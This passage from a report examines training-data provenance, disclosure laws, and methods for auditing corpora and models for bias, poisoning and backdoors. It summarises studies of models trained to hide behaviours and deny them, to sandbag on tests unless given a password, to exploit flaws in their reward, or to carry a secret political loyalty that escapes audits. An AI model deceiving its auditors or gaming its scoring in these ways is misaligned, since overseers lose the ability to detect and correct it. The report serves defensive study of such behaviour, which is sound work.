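Here *H* is the hash function and ‖ means placing one hash after the other. Each round halves the number of hashes, and after 25 rounds only one is left, the root, which the ministry signs. To prove that a particular court judgment is in the corpus, the ministry supplies the judgment and 25 other hashes (800 bytes), and anyone can recompute the root and check it against the signed one. Two people with different versions can find an altered document by comparing their trees from the top down, without comparing all 20 million documents.

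Hashes don't record why a curator chose or removed a document, so a corpus also needs written documentation. Gebru and colleagues proposed a standard questionnaire in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2021). The questions cover who paid for a dataset, how it was collected and cleaned, and whether it is complete or only a sample. A signature proves that the curator gave the answers, but the curator could still be lying.

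### A file that changes after certification

Suppose the ministry certifies version 1.0 of its corpus on 1 March. The corpus includes the official report on the 1994 dam failure, with a sentence about inspectors who had warned of cracks. By June, that sentence is missing from the copy on the download site. Which check can detect the removal depends on who made it and when.

| Who removed the sentence | Compare the file with the manifest | Check the manifest's signature | Compare with a root saved in March |
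|---|---|---|---|
| A hacker who altered only the file | Catches it | Passes | Catches it |
| A hacker who also replaced the manifest | Passes | Catches it | Catches it |
| An official who holds the private key | Passes | Passes | Catches it |
| Anyone, before certification | Passes | Passes | Passes |

An official with the key can sign a new manifest for the altered file and still call it version 1.0. Only someone who saved the March root, such as a foreign library or a developer, can show that the ministry has issued two different versions under the same number. Archived copies exposed the unlogged changes to American health data in much the same way.

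No check catches a change made before certification, because the report was already altered when the ministry certified it. The checks also miss a false page that a rival planted on a local website before the ministry's crawler visited it.

### What official guidance recommends

In May 2025, security agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain recommended most of these tools in voluntary joint guidance, the NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025). Under the guidance, curators sign the original data, and anyone who later changes the data signs the revision. An append-only log records every change. Developers check hashes when they download data and discard any file that fails. If a stored database fails its check at the start of a training run, they stop the run and audit the database.

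The agencies also want curators who publish a dataset to certify, as far as they can, that it contains no malicious or inaccurate material. A signature cannot establish that. The agencies warn in their guidance that content credentials, a kind of signed label for media, do not show whether the content is true.

Web crawls have no trusted original to hash, so the agencies suggest relying on consensus, for example by trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. This makes sense against an attacker who controls a few sites, but applied to news it would favour state-coordinated articles, which many newspapers print in the same words.

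Other parts of the advice also fit this problem poorly. The NSA and its partners tell developers to prefer authoritative sources, but the authoritative source on a disputed event may be the government that caused it. They also suggest adding clean data to outnumber poisoned data, but extra clean text did not stop the simple backdoors that Souly and colleagues tested later that year.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is a taxonomy of attacks published by NIST, the US standards institute. It separates poisoning that makes a model worse in general from poisoning that targets particular inputs or plants a backdoor. It recommends that dataset providers publish hashes, but warns that poisoned text is hard to find in a very large corpus. The taxonomy gives developers and regulators shared terms, though it doesn't require anything of them.

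### Missing and incorrect records

Ordinary datasets fall far short of this standard. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers and lawyers, audited more than 1,800 text datasets that developers use mainly for fine-tuning. Longpre and colleagues reported in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2024 that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for more than 70% of datasets, and that the error rate for licences was above 50%. The team traced the datasets back to their creators and cut the share without a known licence to about 30%. Much of the missing information therefore existed, but people had not passed it on.

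A later audit by the initiative covered nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences, yet over 80% of the source content in widely used datasets carried non-commercial restrictions. These restrictions were no longer visible after people built new datasets from old ones.

A political origin could disappear in the same way if, for example, someone built a new dataset from CCI 4.0 and didn't mention the politically aligned WanJuan text in it. People often fail to record licences correctly, even though the legal consequences give them a reason to. They have less reason to record that an article came from a government script.

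### The European Union's public summaries

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025 and includes open-weight models. The official form, in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), covers both pretraining and post-training. A developer must:

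- choose one of three size ranges for its text: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion
- name every large public dataset, meaning one that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type used in training
- list the top 10% of the web domains it crawled, by amount of content (smaller companies can list fewer)
- name any model on the market that it modified or used to generate training text

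It doesn't have to include the training mixture or identify individual works. It has to name a private dataset only if the dataset is publicly known, and it includes even less detail about commercially licensed data.

Under these rules, a developer could easily use a state corpus without naming it. Suppose a developer trains on six trillion tokens of public datasets, including Torvania's 20 billion. The 3% threshold is then 180 billion tokens, so the developer can describe the ministry's corpus only in general terms, even though that corpus supplies 80% of the Torvanian text. China's first basic corpus, reportedly 50 billion tokens, would pass the threshold only if the developer's public text datasets totalled less than about 1.7 trillion tokens.

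The section on filtering has a similar gap. Developers describe how they removed content illegal under EU law, but not how they removed content illegal only in China.

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026, though developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. A developer can face a fine of 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also evaluate models and restrict their access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But the office checks whether a developer has completed the form correctly, not whether the developer trained on a specific text.

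### What developers have disclosed in Europe

Big developers were slow to comply. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found five documents to assess in January 2026, including one from Microsoft that was not labelled as a summary. They found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Using a 242-item checklist, they scored Switzerland's Apertus highest for transparency, at 92.9%, and Microsoft's Phi-4 lowest, at 33.3%.

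More summaries appeared around the enforcement date, but they often left out information an investigator would need. In August, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled. Most developers that mentioned Common Crawl did not say which release they used. Anyone estimating how much official text a model learned from needs to know the release, because the share of Common Crawl that comes from state-controlled media has changed greatly over the years.

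The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By early December, the AI Accountability Lab had found 80 summaries for its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, and listed 46 models that appeared to need a summary but lacked one.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows how little a completed form can reveal. The only public dataset it names is Common Crawl. In the space for the most relevant web domains, OpenAI lists types of site, including "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals", but names no domains. A reader can't tell whether these portals include the BBC, a Pravda site or China's Xuexi Qiangguo app.

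The lab gave this summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. DeepSeek V4 received a D+ on both measures. Its model card describes the pretraining data in two broad categories. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* found that the disclosure for the earlier V3 model did not separate pages the company had crawled from existing public datasets. An outsider cannot determine from either account whether DeepSeek used an official Chinese corpus.

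The highest grades went to developers that train on open data, such as the French company Pleias and the Swiss team behind Apertus. A model from Poland's digital ministry got a B+ for transparency, a higher grade than any model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. But the grades measure how well developers fill in the form, and the lab can't check the answers against a private corpus.

### California's disclosure law

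California's Training Data Transparency Act took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), it requires developers to post a "high-level" summary, covering 12 topics, of the datasets behind any generative AI system they have made available since January 2022. The topics include the datasets' sources or owners. The law also applies to companies that substantially modify a model, including by fine-tuning (Morrison Foerster, *Exploring California’s Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act*, 2026).

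Developers must say whether they cleaned or modified the data, and why, so a company that deleted political text would have to disclose the change. But the requirement applies only to changes by the developer, so it would not cover newspapers that a ministry had removed before handing over its corpus.

OpenAI and Anthropic responded with general descriptions, which Goodwin (2026) suggests were written to satisfy California's law without revealing details of individual datasets. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) explains that policymakers want such summaries to work like nutrition labels. An inspector can test food to check its label, but the law gives the public no comparable way to test a private corpus.

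Musk's company xAI sued to overturn the law, arguing that it is unconstitutional. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block enforcement while the case continues, because xAI had relied on generalisations and had not shown that it was likely to win (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). An appeals court heard xAI's challenge to that decision on 18 November and had not published a ruling ten days later (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026). The law remains in force in the meantime.

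### Open corpora

The strongest existing practice is to publish the corpus and the code that filtered it, as the Allen Institute does for its Olmo models. An outsider can then search the text for state media and rerun a filter to see what it removed. The Swiss team behind Apertus instead published scripts for rebuilding its corpus, which work only while the original sources remain available.

Open corpora can conflict with privacy and copyright, since a person or publisher may want text removed after release. The curator can delete the document but keep its hash in a log, with the date and reason for the removal. Later users can then see that the corpus changed without reading the deleted text.

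Publishing a corpus doesn't reveal what an editor or censor cut before the crawler collected the text. It also doesn't prove that the developer trained its model only on that corpus.

### Proving which data produced a model

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud addressed that last problem in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). They call their approach proof-of-training-data, meaning any procedure by which a developer can convince a verifier that particular data produced a particular set of weights. It works roughly as follows:

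1. Before training, the developer commits to a random seed, a number that determines the starting weights and the order of the data. This makes it harder to invent a convenient history afterwards.
2. During training, the developer saves the weights at regular intervals, as checkpoints, and records which data it used between them.
3. The verifier picks some intervals, repeats the training from one checkpoint with the recorded data, and sees whether the result matches the next checkpoint.
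4. The verifier also tests the model's memory. A model temporarily predicts text better just after training on it, so documents from an interval should show this improvement at the right checkpoint.

The memory test takes little computing power because the verifier only has to run the model. Repeating the training takes more. If a developer saves 1,000 checkpoints and the verifier repeats ten randomly chosen intervals between them, the check uses about 1% of the original computing power. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the saved weights alone would fill about 140 terabytes at two bytes per parameter.

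A verifier is more likely to catch a false record when more of it is false. Assuming that repeating a falsified interval always exposes it, a verifier who repeats ten random intervals has a 99.9% chance of catching a developer who falsified half the record. The chance falls to 65% if the developer falsified a tenth of the record, and to 1% if they falsified a single interval out of 1,000.

A verifier that repeats the right interval of training might still miss a small addition. Computers round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next, so the verifier has to accept a small mismatch between its weights and the developer's, and a few poisoned documents might change the weights no more than that. The memory test is also better at confirming that a developer used a listed document than at finding one the developer left out of the record.

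The procedure requires the developer to show the verifier its data, code and weights, which many companies would resist. Choi and colleagues tested it on models much smaller than today's commercial ones, and no major developer appears to have published such a proof for a commercial model. Such a proof could establish whether the developer had used a Chinese official corpus in bulk, but not whether the corpus was accurate or who had scripted its articles.

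### Who can read the record?

When a state both shapes and signs a text, the provenance record helps only if outsiders can read it. China's draft standard for training data would have an assessor check the source labels but would not require developers to publish them. The US executive order that launched the Genesis Mission doesn't require publication either.

A private provenance record can make censorship easier. If a regulator bans a newspaper, developers can use a complete set of source labels to find every document they must delete.

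A useful public record of the Torvanian corpus would include what the ministry rejected as well as what it kept. The ministry could publish a catalogue of every newspaper issue it had scanned, with a reason for each one it left out, and deposit the signed root with libraries abroad. A historian could then see that the corpus left out issues from the months after the dam failure, even if copyright prevented the ministry from releasing the articles. The catalogue would need titles and dates as well as hashes, because a library's own scan of the same newspaper page would have a different hash.

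## Can an audit find bias or poison in a corpus or a finished model?

An audit can measure a broad slant in a corpus quite accurately but can easily miss a few hundred planted documents. If the corpus is closed, auditors have to work from the finished model. In experiments with planted behaviours, the best tools found the behaviour a little over half the time, and much less often when the model had learned to hide it well.

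### How much can a sample show?

The simplest audit is to read documents chosen at random. China's rules require people to check a sample of at least 4,000 items. Suppose a corpus has 100 million documents, and 250 of them are poisoned, the number that planted a simple backdoor in earlier experiments. The chance that a sample of 4,000 includes even one of them is

1 − (1 − 250/100,000,000)^4,000 ≈ 0.01

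or about 1%. For a 95% chance, auditors would have to read about 1.2 million documents. At a minute each, that would take one person roughly ten years, and the reader would still have to recognise the poisoned document.

The same sample measures a common slant well. If 2% of the corpus repeats official text, 4,000 documents should include about 80 examples. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98 / 4,000) ≈ 0.0043

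so the auditors' estimate would usually fall between 1.6% and 2.4%. This precision hardly depends on the size of the corpus.

Auditors can learn little about narrow subjects from an overall estimate. If 300 of the 20 million documents in the Torvanian corpus discuss the dam failure, a random sample of 4,000 has only a 6% chance of including one. Searching for documents about the dam and reading all 300 would work better, but only if auditors knew to check that subject. A sample also can't include newspapers that the ministry left out of the corpus, so auditors need an outside catalogue for comparison.

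China's rules also call for a software check of a much larger sample, 10% of the data, which would include about 25 of the 250 poisoned documents. But the pass mark is 98%, so up to 200,000 of the 10 million checked documents can fail. The corpus would pass even if the software flagged all 25. To catch poison, someone would have to investigate the flagged documents instead of just counting them.

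### Matching, duplicates and classifiers

Phrase matching looks for text that resembles a known collection. Waight and colleagues used it to find state-coordinated media in 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX. *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* explains the measure, cosine similarity. If a web page has *a* distinct five-word sequences, an official article has *b*, and they share *s*, the score is roughly *s*/√(*ab*). Two documents with 100 sequences each reach the study's threshold of 0.2 if they share 20. A page with 400 sequences would have to share 40 with an article with 100.

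The match rate differed among the five web crawls that make up CulturaX and was highest, at 2.1%, in one called mC4, so an auditor can't assume that one corpus's rate applies to another. Matching also can't find propaganda that nobody has collected, and it misses reworded text, since changing every fifth word leaves no five-word sequence intact.

Duplicate detection doesn't need a reference collection, and it can reveal a script that many newspapers printed or a passage that someone planted on hundreds of sites. But most repetition is harmless. When the Allen Institute removed duplicates from the web text for Olmo 3, it deleted three of every four documents. An auditor would have to look at what repeats and where, ideally before the developer deletes the copies.

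Classifiers can look for meaning as well as wording. In the corpus of 100 million, a classifier that catches 99% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags only 0.1% of clean ones would flag about 250 poisoned documents and 100,000 clean ones. One person could read them all in about a year, a great improvement on random sampling. But a classifier that accurate would probably need good examples of the poison.

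*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* tested a more realistic classifier on conversations that encouraged extreme acts in support of a politician. The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random training conversations from 1 to 5 for concern. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven top-rated conversations were poisoned. When 3.125% was poisoned, one of the three top-rated conversations was. These results are enough to start an investigation, but the 12.5% sample should have contained about 12 poisoned conversations, so the model probably gave most of them lower ratings. A one-sided article about a dam would be much harder to spot than encouragement of political violence.

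Some poisoned data contains nothing that looks suspicious. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes poisoned data that survived 11 data-level defences, and it recommends auditing the trained model too. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, October 2026) shows that data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

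### What can auditors do when the data is closed?

Auditors who can't see the corpus can still test the model, and some tests require only a chat window.

| Method | Access needed | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the same question in several languages | Chat | Misses a slant that is equal in every language |
| Test for memorised phrases | Chat or text completion | Shows that a model saw a text, not that the text changed its answers |
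| Compare answers with those of other models | Chat with each model | Misses a slant that all the models share |
| Compare internal features | Both models' weights | Produces many false leads |
| Trace answers to training text | The whole corpus | Misses paraphrases and can't prove cause |
| Estimate each document's influence | The corpus and the weights | Costs too much for trillions of tokens |
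| Scan for backdoors | Usually the weights | Misses unfamiliar kinds of trigger or behaviour |

Comparing models' answers across languages has given the most consistent results. In Waight and colleagues' audit, all nine newer models showed the same slant in Chinese. The team's memorisation tests also showed that commercial models had probably seen official text in training.

Auditors can also ask a censored model whether its own answer was true. Casademunt and colleagues found that Chinese models could identify their own false answers almost as well as an uncensored model. This method would presumably fail if the corpus had omitted the relevant facts.

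An auditor who has the weights of two models can look for differences inside them. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. They recorded both models' internal activity on 100 million matched tokens of the same text. Then they trained a program to describe this activity as a combination of features, which are patterns that often correspond to a recognisable idea. They reserved some features for each model alone, because earlier versions of the method tended to find only what the models had in common.

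One of the features found only in Qwen concerned alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but it responded with propaganda when the researchers strengthened this feature and answered more truthfully when they weakened it. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism, which could turn a balanced answer into a claim of American superiority.

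The Communist Party feature appeared in all five training runs and the American one in four. Narrower features, on subjects such as Taiwan's sovereignty, appeared in two or three. Most features that seemed unique to one model didn't correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, so Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method for finding leads that other tests can check. They don't claim to know whether the political features came from the models' pretraining text or from deliberate training.

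### Tracing an answer to its source

If a developer opens its corpus, auditors can search for the text behind an answer. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that does this for the Allen Institute's Olmo models. For the largest model, it searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. It works in three steps:

1. Before anyone uses the tool, it builds an index of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that follows.
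2. It looks up each part of the model's answer in this index. The neighbouring entries reveal the longest passage that the answer and the corpus share.
3. It keeps the longest and most unusual passages, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks them by relevance.

Tracing an answer of about 450 tokens takes 4.5 seconds on average. The results are only moderately relevant. GPT-4o gave the top-ranked document an average score of 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 3.

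An OLMoTrace match shows where a model could have learned a phrase, but Liu and colleagues warn that it doesn't show that the document caused the answer. The tool also requires exact wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a test on computer code in which researchers had renamed the variables. OLMoTrace did well on fragments of seven tokens. On fragments longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower than another method on a 100-point measure of how highly it ranked the true source. A paraphrased party slogan could be similarly hard to trace.

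Influence estimates try to measure cause more directly. For any text, a program can calculate a gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error on that text. Training on a document for one step with learning rate *η* changes the model's error on an answer by about

−*η* *g*(document) · *g*(answer)

where *g* is the gradient for each text and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. A large negative number means that the document made the answer more likely. Calculating this for every document would take about as much computing power as a full pass through the training data. Liu and colleagues describe influence methods as effective on a small scale but too expensive for trillions of tokens. An auditor might use text search to find a few thousand candidates and estimate the influence of only those.

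### Scanning for backdoors

Auditors will find it hard to detect a backdoor by questioning a model, because they don't know the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that relies on what the model has memorised. *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026) explains that poisoned models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. The right prompt can make a model reproduce parts of those examples, often including the trigger.

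The scanner then tests fragments of this text. A trigger tends to draw the model's attention almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and makes the output much more predictable. Part of a trigger often works too, so the scanner doesn't have to recover it exactly.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The lack of false alarms is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 13 right. The scanner also recovered a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models that wrote insecure code, whose output varies. Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defences. It would probably be poorly suited to detecting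 propaganda, because a slanted answer about the Torvanian dam could take many forms.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, searched for triggers without running the model. The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models. It was less reliable when the attacker trained the model to evade detection. In eight such models, the weights still contained signs of the trigger, but the method's final ranking no longer put the trigger first.

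A political backdoor may be triggered by a prompt's meaning rather than by an odd phrase. For example, a model might slant its answers only when a user seems to be a Torvanian voter. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover such triggers when they already knew what the backdoor did. They succeeded in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* had more success by looking for the general subject of a trigger. The researchers trained a clean model to imitate the suspect model, then ranked 518 groups of prompts by how much the two models' internal activity still differed. In one model, the trigger was an obsession with Harry Potter, and even ordinary questions about Harry Potter produced unusually large differences. All eight backdoored models showed a strong signal.

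The signal was much weaker for censorship in Qwen2.5, and for a DeepSeek model neither of the two relevant groups ranked in the top ten. An arbitrary string of characters is also hard to find this way, because no ordinary prompt resembles it. The researchers caution that a clean result doesn't prove a model has no hidden behaviour.

Auditors without access to a model's weights have fewer options. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) repeatedly fed a model's output back to it as the next prompt. Across six models, 2.16% of attempts found a trigger, compared with 0.83% when the researchers repeated the same prompt. On clean models, 2 of 1,185 attempts produced a false alarm. An auditor could make more attempts, but 200 attempts in one experiment found nothing.

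### What happens in blind audits?

In a blind audit, one team plants a behaviour and another looks for it without knowing what it is. In a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams discovered a model's hidden aim of exploiting flaws in how it was scored during training. Later experiments have had less encouraging results.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested auditing tools on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and had been trained not to confess to it. The auditor, an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could make ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any was right, which is a generous standard.

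With only a chat window, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model write many varied passages for the audited model to continue. Tools that examine the model's internal activity did less well. One tool meant to make the audited model more honest lowered success to 22.3%, partly because the model then reported faults it didn't have.

The right tool could make a particular bias much easier to find. In one version of a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, chat alone revealed the bias in 1 of 16 attempts. Two of the tools that supplied varied prompts raised this to 15 of 16.

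The agent's success also depended on how the model had learned the behaviour. Across all the tools, it found 51.3% of behaviours in the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents describing the behaviour, and 22.2% in the hardest group, which had learned from sample conversations and received stronger training against confessing. The documents in the experiment described the model itself, which a newspaper archive wouldn't do. The higher rate therefore may not apply to state corpora, even though they also consist mostly of documents.

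Auditors can easily accuse the wrong model, as an experiment led by the UK AI Security Institute shows. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes five models, two of which deliberately did badly on tests of ability unless a password was present. The other three had harmless quirks, such as switching languages. With 160 hours of staff time, the auditors flagged all three harmless models and missed one of the two underperforming ones. Once they were allowed to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly, slightly worse than tossing a coin. A political bias might be easier or harder to find than a hidden ability, so these results are only a rough guide.

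| Hidden behaviour | What the auditors had | Success |
|---|---|---|
| One of 14 behaviours | Chat | 35.5% of attempts |
| One of 14 behaviours | Chat and varied passages to continue | 58.0% of attempts |
| Deliberate underperformance | Prompts and internal activity | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
| Deliberate underperformance | Permission to train the models as well | 2 of 5 models classified correctly |
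| Loyalty to a politician | Chat-style tests and the condition that activates the loyalty | 0% |
| Loyalty to a politician | Chat-style tests and the politician's name | 0% to 17%, depending on the model and technique |

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* reports the results for political loyalty. Auditors who don't know the beneficiary could test every combination of actor and condition, but the researchers expect this to cost too much. Testing 50 possible actors under 100 conditions, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 100,000 conversations. Auditors of a state's corpus can start with the government that curated it, but in the study, knowing the politician's name raised the detection rate to only 17% at best.

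### Who should audit a state's corpus?

Searching for poison requires little political judgement. If a phrase makes a model write gibberish, the Torvanian culture ministry and its critics would agree that something is wrong. Balance is harder to audit, because people who disagree about a subject usually disagree about what a balanced account of it would include.

If a corpus reflected what people had published about the dam, the 300 official documents would outweigh the 200 newspaper articles. That standard favors whoever publishes most, and a government can publish cheaply. Giving every account equal space would help a rival that had invented a story about sabotage. Weighing each account by its evidence would be fairer, but the auditors would then have to decide why the dam failed.

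Auditors can avoid some of these disputes by testing for consistency. If a model calls one government's blocking of websites "lawful management" and another's "censorship", auditors can object without deciding which term is right. Researchers have tested models this way by swapping the countries in a question. Such tests wouldn't catch a model that deferred equally to every government.

Auditors can also check whether an answer mentions that a dispute exists. Historians who disagree about why the dam failed could still agree that newspapers blamed the minister, so an answer that leaves this out is incomplete whatever the cause.

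Auditors' views affect what they look for. The US government's CAISI scores models on Chinese Communist Party talking points, while China lets developers assess their own models against TC260's list of risks, which begins with violations of socialist core values. An American auditor might never think to look for American exceptionalism in Llama. Jiralerspong and Bricken found it because their method compared Llama with another model and searched each for features the other lacked.

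AI models used as auditors may be biased themselves. In at least four of the studies in this section, Claude models rated answers, labelled prompts or carried out the investigation, so a bias in Claude could affect several audits that otherwise look independent.

Neither the ministry nor a rival government should be the only auditor of the ministry's corpus. A better auditor might be a panel that includes one reader chosen by the ministry, one chosen by its critics, and a librarian from a country with no stake in the dispute. Each would score the same 4,000 documents separately. If one reader judged 2% of them slanted and another judged 6%, the gap would be about nine times the margin of error on the lower figure. A larger sample would not settle that disagreement, so the panel should publish both figures and the documents the readers disagreed about.
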